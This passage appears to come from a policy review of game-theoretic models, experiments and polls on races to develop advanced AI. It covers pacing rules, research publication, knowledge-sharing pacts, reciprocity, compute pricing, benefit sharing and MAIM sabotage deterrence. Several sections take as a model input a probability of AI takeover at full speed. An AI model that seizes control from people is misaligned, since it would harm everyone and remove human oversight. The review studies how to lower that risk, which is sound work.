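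In the resulting race, the companies put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. The chance of catastrophe under the rule is about 6 percent. It would fall to 4.1 percent if every company also had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety.

Gan then removes the two forces one at a time, and repeats the exercise with a much lower danger at full speed.

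| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the contest | 12% | 10% |
| Risk without the externality | 33% | 8% |
| Risk without either (common rule) | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the reduction, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order in which the contest and the externality are removed matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates responds three times as strongly to any reason for speed, including the prize. Removing either force therefore removes much of the other's effect too, and that shared effect is attributed to whichever force is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest has the larger effect when the danger is 75 percent, and the externality does when it is 25 percent.

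### What the decomposition can and cannot establish

Gan assumed that racing companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and chose the strength of the contest, κ, to produce that share, rather than estimating κ from data on companies. At that share, the value of a month is 8.3 percentage points, of which discounting and the externality explain 0.75. The rest counts as the effect of the contest because the model contains nothing else that could explain the haste. In practice, investors' impatience or a company's belief that its own AI is safer than a rival's could also cause such haste.

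A low estimate of the danger would have the same effect. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality alone push companies in the model past the 50 percent research share, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but executives with similar views could race hard without caring much who wins. A policy aimed at the contest would then have little effect on them, while better evidence about the danger might affect them more.

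The risk figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals by a forecasting group. The group assumed three companies, a takeoff of 1.5 years, and a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed, compared with 40 percent under a regulator that caps risk. It offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan had to decide what the regulator would do, and treated the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start.

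If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the model can't be calibrated, because no value of κ makes companies settle on a 50 percent research share. With κ held at 0.075, companies facing such a short takeoff put the maximum 95 percent of their computing power into capability research. The model also gives companies no income from customers during the takeoff, which removes a reason to keep serving them and makes extreme research shares more likely.

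The common rule is extreme, cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. The takeoff ends within 69 months only because the supply of computing power doubles every six months. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent. That figure may be more relevant to a rule that covered only American companies, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted development.

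The percentages in the decomposition therefore only illustrate how the two forces interact. The finding that companies race faster than they would under a common rule is more robust, because it holds whenever slower development lowers the hazard more when research shares are higher.

### Decisiveness and the number of companies

Much depends on decisiveness, which κ represents in Gan's model. Changing κ alone gives the following results.

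| Chance of the prize for a company one year ahead of two level rivals | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 33% (a head start has no effect) | 12% |
| 44% | 49% |
| 55% (Gan's baseline) | 75% |
| 75% | 81% |

Even a modest advantage for the leader produces most of the danger. The increase from 55 to 75 percent adds little danger because companies reach the limit of what they can spend on capability research. Policies that help customers switch to a later product would lower decisiveness, but they would have to remove most of the leader's advantage to bring the risk near 12 percent.

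The number of companies also has a large effect. In the baseline, where extra companies add no danger of their own, two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent risk. With three companies, the share rises to 50 percent and the risk to 75 percent. With four or five, the share is 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. So in both models, a merger between leading companies could make the race safer, contrary to the usual presumption in favour of more competition. Neither model compares the lower risk with the higher prices or the concentration of power that a merger might bring.

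### One company's restraint

If one of Gan's three companies alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds all three. A milder cut by one company, to 10 percent research, lowers the risk to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three make it.

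When one company slows down a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what each surviving company keeps whether it wins or loses. They slow down if the prize is larger than in the baseline and speed up if it is smaller. The baseline is exactly between these two cases, so its moderately encouraging result for larger cuts is a weak basis for predicting how real competitors would react.

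Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can last without outside enforcement. They disagree mostly because the companies in their models have different options. Gan's companies choose a research share once and cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge, while Fudenberg and Koh's can speed up as soon as they see a rival do so. A pledge among real companies would therefore be more likely to hold if each could quickly check what the others were doing internally.

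### Publishing findings and auditing safety

Gan finds one arrangement that slows the race without a rule on speed. If every company published all its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each company's research would also make every company's systems more dangerous, so the externality would disappear too. Companies would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

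A narrower proposal from the AI Futures Project relies on similar logic. Companies would use perhaps 25 percent of their computing power for safety research and publish the results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models' capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Regulators would therefore have less need to judge which projects were really about safety.

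Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication. A delay gives the publishing company a head start, and keeping research private gives companies a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would benefit from publication. Another danger is that companies might not cut their research as the model predicts. If they kept working at the old rate while sharing everything they learned, they could speed one another up.

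Disclosure in Fudenberg and Koh's model lets a rival learn how advanced a company is and respond, but the company keeps its lead, which full publication would give away. A company might therefore accept disclosure and refuse full publication, particularly if its value to investors depends on what it alone knows.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each company still gains as much from speed. It can reduce risk only by increasing safety work or making it more productive. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, while capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent of computing power.

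More productive safety research has a similar effect. A 25 percent increase in its productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63 percent if companies kept their old pace, but they would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain, so safety work still reduced the risk overall.

Audits might affect speed in a way the model does not cover. If auditors told each company how far its rivals' internal AI models had advanced, they would shorten the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it provides this benefit only if they choose to share them.

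## Models of arrangements that reduce the pressure

Audits do not reduce what a developer stands to gain from speed. Other arrangements change the payoffs, for example by making second place more attractive or a bid for dominance more likely to fail, but each works only under particular conditions.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A leader could offer to share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a pact between two states, with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as its example. Both states accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI until one discovery, which nobody can identify in advance, produces transformative AI and ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes a failure that harms both states.

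Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to acting without one, which usually means a race. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets free technology. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting.

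If ordinary AI earns little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal. If it earns more, even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps researching for the income. A pact can then fail because the gap is so small that the laggard has a good chance of winning and would rather race, or so large that the leader will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides accept the pact only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard refuses when the gap is one, and the leader when it is three or more.

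Higher stakes can make this pact easier to reach. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If that loss falls to 1, no gap works, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. Higher income from ordinary AI makes the pact harder to reach, narrowing the range of workable gaps until none remain.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but then the gap widens with every discovery. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the money, so the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point. A leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying earlier still, and repeating this reasoning can rule out the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard can always threaten to resume the race. In some cases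 where ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off, Stafford and Trager found that only sharing works. In other cases, only payments work.

The pact can survive some secrecy. If the laggard can research in secret, it may still choose not to when transformative AI is distant or failures are very damaging, since it receives the leader's older discoveries anyway. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a timetable for handing over one discovery every few periods. But an unlucky leader might have nothing new to hand over, and the laggard would then resume racing because it could not tell bad luck from cheating. In both versions, only one side is unable to observe the other.

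In the model, ordinary knowledge and transformative AI lie on the same path, so each transfer also brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough. If the pact collapsed, the laggard would restart from a more advanced position. A leader that cared about ratios, as in Mosher's argument, might also object.

### Copying a rival's care

Reciprocity requires no transfer of technology. A developer using this strategy takes safety precautions at first, then does whatever its rival did in the previous round. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tested the strategy against developers who always take precautions and those who never do. It used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

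In one model, two developers race through a number of rounds towards AI supremacy in some field. Each round brings some income, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that takes safety precautions pays for them, while one that skips them moves s times as fast but loses everything with probability p.

When supremacy is near, the prize matters far more than the income. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it and finish s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Joint care is therefore better for them when (1 − p)s is below 1, or

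p > 1 − 1/s

Care spreads through the population only under a stricter condition:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from comparing the two strategies against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 0.5.

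At a speed advantage of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 percent and a stag hunt from 67 to 78 percent. Carelessness still spreads in the stag hunt because being careful is too risky against an unknown rival.

Reciprocity does not help in a short race, because one careful round gives a careless rival a head start that it never loses. In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and a one-round head start is worth almost nothing. The table applies the payoff formulas of Han and colleagues to a case where care costs 1 per round, the market is worth 4 per round, and a careless developer has a 10 percent chance of being caught and losing that round's income.

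| Supremacy is | Joint care pays better when p is above | Unconditional care spreads when p is above | Reciprocity spreads when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| Distant | 50% | 56% | 25% |

An earlier draft, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), concluded that reciprocity is enough when supremacy is distant, even if monitoring is weak. It also warned that advertising the imminent arrival of human-level AI could make developers less careful. The later version adds that developers can be too cautious when supremacy is distant. In the table, reciprocity spreads at risks between 25 and 50 percent, where joint carelessness would earn the developers more.

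That second conclusion is based only on the developers' earnings, and the public might not accept a one in three chance of disaster so that developers could earn more. The 25 percent figure also depends on the formulas giving a reciprocating developer no risk of disaster when it cuts corners in response to a careless rival. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be about 50 percent.

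Adding developers makes the problem worse. The more there are, the more likely it is that at least one will ignore safety and win. This widens the range of risk levels at which carelessness spreads even though it would be better if all developers took care.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

If reciprocity fails in a short race, rivals can agree on penalties before the race starts. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can promise to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer is penalized for carelessness only if it made the promise and then broke it.

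At intermediate risks, the most successful strategy for a developer is to promise, keep the promise, punish a partner that cheats, and cut corners against anyone who refuses to promise. Refusing therefore brings no advantage over a developer who follows this strategy.

Punishment slows both the cheat and the developer that punishes it, and it works well only if it slows the cheat a lot and the punisher little. A careful developer moves at a speed of 1 and a cheat at 1.5. In the favourable case, punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, which leaves the cheat at 0.5 and the punisher at 0.7, so the punisher can still overtake. In the unfavourable case, it slows each of them by 1. The punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheating survives. An outside institution could impose the penalty instead, without slowing the honest partner. Han and colleagues found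 similar results for this arrangement.

One argument for voluntary promises over penalties for all careless development is that blanket penalties also discourage speed when the risk is low and speed benefits the developers. A regulator would have to know the risk in advance to avoid this, which isn't necessary when developers choose whether to promise. But the argument leaves out harm to the public, and the model behind it covers only pairs of developers. A promise among five companies, any of which could refuse, would be harder to arrange.

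### Changing the price of computing power

A government or cloud company that sells computing power can influence a race through its prices. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms all the developers.

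Let α be how fast safety improves with computing power, β how fast performance improves, and θ how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. For two identical developers, more expensive computing power increases safety only if

θ > α/β

If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is a θ of 1. Developers who doubled their computing power without changing how they divided it would raise their odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 percent at a θ of 0.5 and lower them by 29 percent at a θ of 2. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely. In that case, high prices for computing power would make the race safer, and cheap computing power for everyone would make it more dangerous.

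A seller could also favour one developer with a discount. As that developer's price approaches zero, so does the chance of disaster, because its rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can increase the danger, because it speeds up one developer without taking its rivals out of the race.

Subsidising the most careful developer can backfire. It is reliably the better choice only when that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does and the danger comes solely from the winner of the race. If the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the less worried one. With a comfortable lead, that developer has less reason to cut corners, and its more worried rival will not cut many corners to catch up.

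Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. The result for a very large subsidy assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might spend the subsidy on speed. The seller cannot prevent this through price alone, since the same chips can be used for speed or safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for developers who commit to a level of safety.

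A subsidy large enough to decide the race also creates the outcome rivals fear most. A government could impose such a subsidy on domestic companies, but a foreign government would probably see it as an attempt to win.

### Guaranteeing the losers a share

Rivals could instead agree that whoever wins will share the gains. In the race of *Racing to the Precipice*, this lowers enmity (e), because losing to a rival is no longer so much worse than winning. If a disaster leaves everyone with nothing and the teams care only about their own payoffs,

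e = 1 − (what each loser receives / what the winner keeps)

If one of two teams wins and gives the other a third of its gains, it keeps twice as much as it gives, so e falls from 1 to 0.5. When neither team knows its capability and µ is 1, this reduces the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. The table also covers teams that count a rival's gain against their own, and a winner who divides the shared part equally among four losers.

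| Part of the gains the winner gives away | Chance of disaster, two teams, r = 0 | Two teams, r = 1/2 | Five teams, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| A fifth | 33% | 61% | 79% |
| A third | 0% | 50% | 77% |
| Half | 0% | 0% | 73% |

With two teams, concern over relative position (r) raises the share the winner must give away for complete safety from 33 to 44 percent. At r = 1, giving away less than half makes no difference, because enmity stays at 2. With five teams, the winner would have to give away 76 percent even at r = 0.

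Under a related proposal, the Windfall Clause, developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions and join more often when the race is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw, even after learning one another's capabilities.

A donation to good causes may reduce enmity less than a payment to the losers. In the race above, a firm that cares only about its own profit gets nothing if a rival wins, with or without the donation, so its enmity remains at 1. Donations lower enmity if the firm values the good causes, or if a disaster would impose a cost on it beyond the loss of the prize. If that extra cost equaled the value of the prize, a promise to donate half the winnings would lower the firm's enmity from 0.5 to 0.33.

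Any promise to share the gains must bind the winner after the race. Courts might enforce it against a company, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could keep everything. This is the commitment problem from Powell's model, and it is worst when the losers most need the guarantee.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

States that cannot rely on each other's promises might use threats to restrain each other. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference or cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

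The name recalls nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation after an attack. Tan argues that retaliation can't deter a race for AGI, since a state could not strike back once a rival had beaten it to a working, obedient AGI. A threat of sabotage therefore has to work before the project is complete.

The larger the advantage a state expects from superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it from bidding for dominance. Suppose a state must spend 2 units on a bid and would gain 10 if it succeeded. Sabotage deters the bid if it would stop the project more than 80 percent of the time. If the gain is 100, sabotage has to work more than 98 percent of the time.

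*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage is unlikely to be so reliable. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed centrifuges used to enrich uranium, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If sabotage only causes delay, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

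The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as one threshold, and expects rivals would have months to notice and respond. MIRI replies that this may leave too little time, and that a state could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, and the proposal's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them, but a state can't make a precise threat until it knows what its rival is doing.

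When projects are hidden, a state might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might attack a harmless data centre and start a conflict. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that counting chips and data centres would not prevent such errors, because better algorithms can produce sudden progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 by releasing a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American counterparts. Espionage might reveal more, but a state could also use it to steal technology and speed up its own project.

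Better security could make deterrence less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour mutual deterrence over racing because it slows both sides. But they warn that AI projects might become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving states with only missile strikes to threaten.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. On this view, governments will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful question is how to make the resulting standoff more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default. Such threats could lead states to restrain their own developers or to carry out increasingly destructive attacks. MIRI proposes setting the thresholds much earlier,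 at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some benefits of advanced AI.

### Verification and actors who stay outside

The remedies require different kinds of information. They also differ in what happens if a capable developer or state refuses to take part.

| Remedy | What someone has to verify | Effect of one capable outsider |
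|---|---|---|
| Knowledge sharing | That the laggard does no research and the leader shares; some pacts survive if one side cannot check | The leader can no longer be sure of winning, so it has less reason to share |
| Reciprocity | Whether each rival was careful in the last round | Rivals copy the outsider's carelessness |
| Voluntary commitments | Whether those who promised kept their word | No promise takes effect with the outsider |
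| Prices for computing power | Who buys it and at what price | A developer with its own chips escapes a price rise |
| Benefit sharing | The winner's gains and what it pays out | The losers get nothing if the outsider wins |
| Threat of sabotage | Where projects are and how advanced they are | The threat still applies if rivals can find the project |

Benefit sharing has an advantage over the agreements on conduct because nobody has to inspect a rival's safety work during the race. It still reduces enmity when a competitor stays outside the agreement, but by less. If two of three equally placed companies each promise the other a third of their gains, each one's average enmity is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if they were the only competitors. The outsider's enmity stays at 1.

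Reciprocity and voluntary commitments are more fragile, because each developer holds back only if its rivals do too. A large subsidy needs no consent from other developers, but it can fail if an outsider has comparable resources. Sabotage also needs no consent and is the only remedy here aimed directly at those who refuse to cooperate, but it requires the most information about them, and an error could start a war. Gan found that full publication of research would end the contest among companies, but an outsider could use everything the others published and share nothing in return.

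## Experiments and surveys with people

Models require assumptions about how competitors respond to one another, and real people may respond differently. Researchers have done a good deal of work on how people behave in contests and judge trade agreements, but much less on AI races.

### A two-player race with private risk

The experiment closest to an AI race is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran it online with participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant acted as a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance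 of ending after each round, so it was expected to last nine rounds on average. When the race ended, the player who had moved further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent risk. The game gave players a reason to beat each other, but one player's setback did not hurt the other.

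Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found almost no difference. They also expected people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but the gamble choices did not predict Unsafe play. In a 10 percent condition added later, Unsafe play was more common than at 60 or 90 percent, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants therefore did respond to risk, but not between the 60 and 90 percent levels in the original plan.

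The rules may explain why 60 and 90 percent looked so similar. A single Unsafe move beats a rival who always chooses Safe, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Decisiveness is therefore as high as it can be in this game. In a nine-round race, that one move creates a setback risk of about 7 percent under the 60 percent maximum and 10 percent under the 90 percent maximum. The player can expect about 103 points in the first case and 99 in the second, compared with 59 for staying Safe and splitting the prize. A player who plans only one Unsafe move thus has little reason to care which maximum applies.

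### How players responded to a rival and to their own position

Neither hypothesis was supported, so Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's choices. When the two players were about level and the participant had just chosen Safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time. This response resembles the reciprocal strategy in the models of Han and colleagues.

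The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. The type of model that Domingos and Han registered in advance gives each pair of players its own baseline level of Unsafe play. Under that model, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057, meaning chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Copying remains plausible, since a player who fails to match a rival's Unsafe move may lose the whole prize, but its strength is uncertain from this experiment.

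The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The table shows how one extra step of lead changed the odds of choosing Unsafe in the analysis that takes first-round choices into account.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player Unsafe | +19% |
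| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were ahead were clearly more cautious only when both players had just chosen Safe. The p-value for that result is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. In simpler versions of the analysis that estimate one effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

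The effect of position is also hard to interpret in this game because it depends on the players' own choices. A player's lead is half the difference between the two players' numbers of Unsafe choices, so whoever is ahead has always chosen Unsafe more often so far. Comparing leaders with laggards therefore mixes the effect of being ahead with any tendency to take more risks from the start. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would separate the two.

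Even a strong effect of position would not have shown that participants feared falling behind. Losers faced no setback, so a player who was sure to lose could earn an extra 1.4 points a round from Unsafe at no risk. A leader who was sure to win a nine-round race under the 90 percent maximum would give up about 11 expected points with each additional Unsafe choice. Players who cared only about their own points would therefore choose Unsafe when far behind and avoid it when far ahead. The trailing competitor in Stafford and colleagues' model is different, because it takes risks even though a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone else.

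Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, like those of Han and colleagues, with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three risk levels, but payoffs have little influence in its best-fitting version. A player comparing two strategies 50 points apart would switch to the better one only about 62 percent of the time, so much of the predicted behaviour is noise.

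The experiment cannot measure the relative-gains weight r. The prize went to whoever finished ahead, so participants who wanted only points had the same reason to hurry as those who enjoyed beating the other player. The same would be true of language models, which have also played this game.

### Gambling to win and paying to stay ahead

According to Domingos and Han's summary of earlier contest experiments, people often take greater risks when this improves their relative performance, when they have little chance of winning, or when the winner takes more of the reward. The last two findings fit the race models, in which weak teams cut corners on safety and a prize that goes entirely to the winner raises enmity (e). But the effects vary with the rules of the contest and with players' standing, gender and record of earlier wins and losses, so the findings don't support a general rule that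 people who are behind take more risks.

These contests reward rank with money, so they can't show whether people value rank itself. A better test is whether people will give something up to stay ahead. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) describes research by Sidanius and colleagues on "Vladimir's choice", named after an Eastern European folk tale. In the tale, God offers the peasant Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan receives twice as much, and Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes so that Ivan will lose both.

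By the formula used for developers, Vladimir loses 1 and Ivan loses 2, so Vladimir's utility changes by −1 + 2r. This is better for him than wishing for nothing when r is above 1/2, a higher threshold than the 1/3 at which the game between careful and careless developers becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Research of this kind has repeatedly found that some people favour their group's relative position even when this lowers what the group receives. Mutz and Kim think it unlikely that most people would choose this way. The choice is more common among people who see groups as competitors and among those high in social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone prefers hierarchy between groups to equality. A population's average r could therefore be misleading, because a few people may have a high r while many have an r near zero. For a safety agreement, the r that matters is that of the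 people who run companies and governments.

### Whether people judge trade deals by a rival's gain

Trade agreements, like safety agreements, can benefit both sides while benefiting one more. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions of an agreement and compare the answers. *Motivations for choice* (Rousseau, 2002) used this method with undergraduates at four American universities and, separately, with members of the public in Virginia.

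According to Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), Rousseau asked whether respondents would support a trade agreement that helped the American economy a little and the partner's economy a lot. The partner was Canada, Japan, China or Russia, depending on the version. Respondents were more willing to accept the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Every version gave the other country more, so the comparison shows that the partner's identity matters but does not show how much the unequal division lowered support.

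Rousseau also found that concern for relative gains varied with people's beliefs and the situation. Some people followed other rules, such as fairness, and some focused on relative gains when outcomes were gains but on absolute gains when outcomes were losses. If that carried over to AI, an agreement might provoke less concern about who gains more if governments presented it as preventing a disaster rather than as sharing benefits.

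In December 2013, Mutz and Kim asked 2,350 people from a national sample about trade policies that would create or destroy jobs, and varied what happened to the partner country. When the United States gained jobs, average support on a four-point scale was nearly the same whether the partner gained jobs (2.78) or lost them (2.74). Whether Americans gained mattered much more. Only 22 percent favoured a policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one.

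Although the averages were similar, people reacted in opposite ways. People below the median in social dominance orientation preferred the policy that helped both countries. Those above it preferred the policy that hurt the partner, as did the half of the sample who had said months earlier that trade helps one country and hurts the other. Respondents even thought that Americans gained less when the partner gained too, although the number of American jobs gained was the same in each description. People may therefore underestimate how much their own side gains from an agreement that helps both.

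Yeung and Quek point out that two reactions could cancel out in this design. A policy that eliminates foreigners' jobs gives the United States a relative gain, but it also makes respondents responsible for harming people. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, Yeung and Quek separated these considerations in an experiment with 1,733 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some respondents read about removing import limits, which would benefit both countries. Others read about imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt foreigners. Within each group, a random subset also read that the effect would be greater on foreigners than on Americans. Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6.

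| Policy and partner | Support without the extra information | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain; China gains more | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Both sides gain; unnamed country gains more | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| China loses more than the US gains | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Unnamed country loses more than the US gains | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence here that a rival's larger gain reduces support for a mutually beneficial deal. When the rival was China, the share of respondents in favour fell by about 11 percentage points. The drop was smaller for an unnamed country and could be due to chance (p = 0.083). The difference between the two drops is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the experiment suggests but does not establish that rivalry with China increased concern over relative advantage. Still, average support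 for the deal that gave China more stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

The last two rows count against a high r. Respondents liked import limits less after learning that they would hurt China more, whereas someone who wanted above all to get further ahead of China should have liked them more. Respondents disliked being left behind by a partner, but most did not want to gain at its expense. This fits Grieco's written description of states as defensive better than it fits his formula.

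People may also refuse a deal because they think it is unfair. *Fair Play?* (Brutger and Rathbun, 2020) reports a national survey in which fairness was crucial to Americans' support for possible trade deals. People object more to an unfair deal when they are the ones it leaves behind, a pattern the paper calls "myopic fairness." Someone who refuses a deal for this reason can look just like someone worried about a rival's power. A more equal division would satisfy the first person, but the second might also need protection against a stronger rival.

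Yeung and Quek also describe a 2001 experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro that varied how the gains were divided and which country was the partner. Many respondents favoured trade restrictions most when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy. Powell's argument predicts this if people fear what such a country could do with its gains, but dislike of an enemy would produce the same answers.

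### Polls that weigh AI safety against the race with China

Polls on AI address the issue directly, but the results depend on what respondents have to give up for safety. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question didn't mention a rival, so the answers don't show whether respondents would still accept slower development if it meant falling behind one.

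Support seems less secure once a question mentions a rival. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might give up its lead in AI to China. Republicans were less supportive than others, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a September 2026 Politico poll. In that poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

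The two questions involve different sacrifices. The United States might lose its lead under stricter rules, but respondents can hope it won't, whereas slowing down gives up speed by definition. The polls also used different samples five months apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

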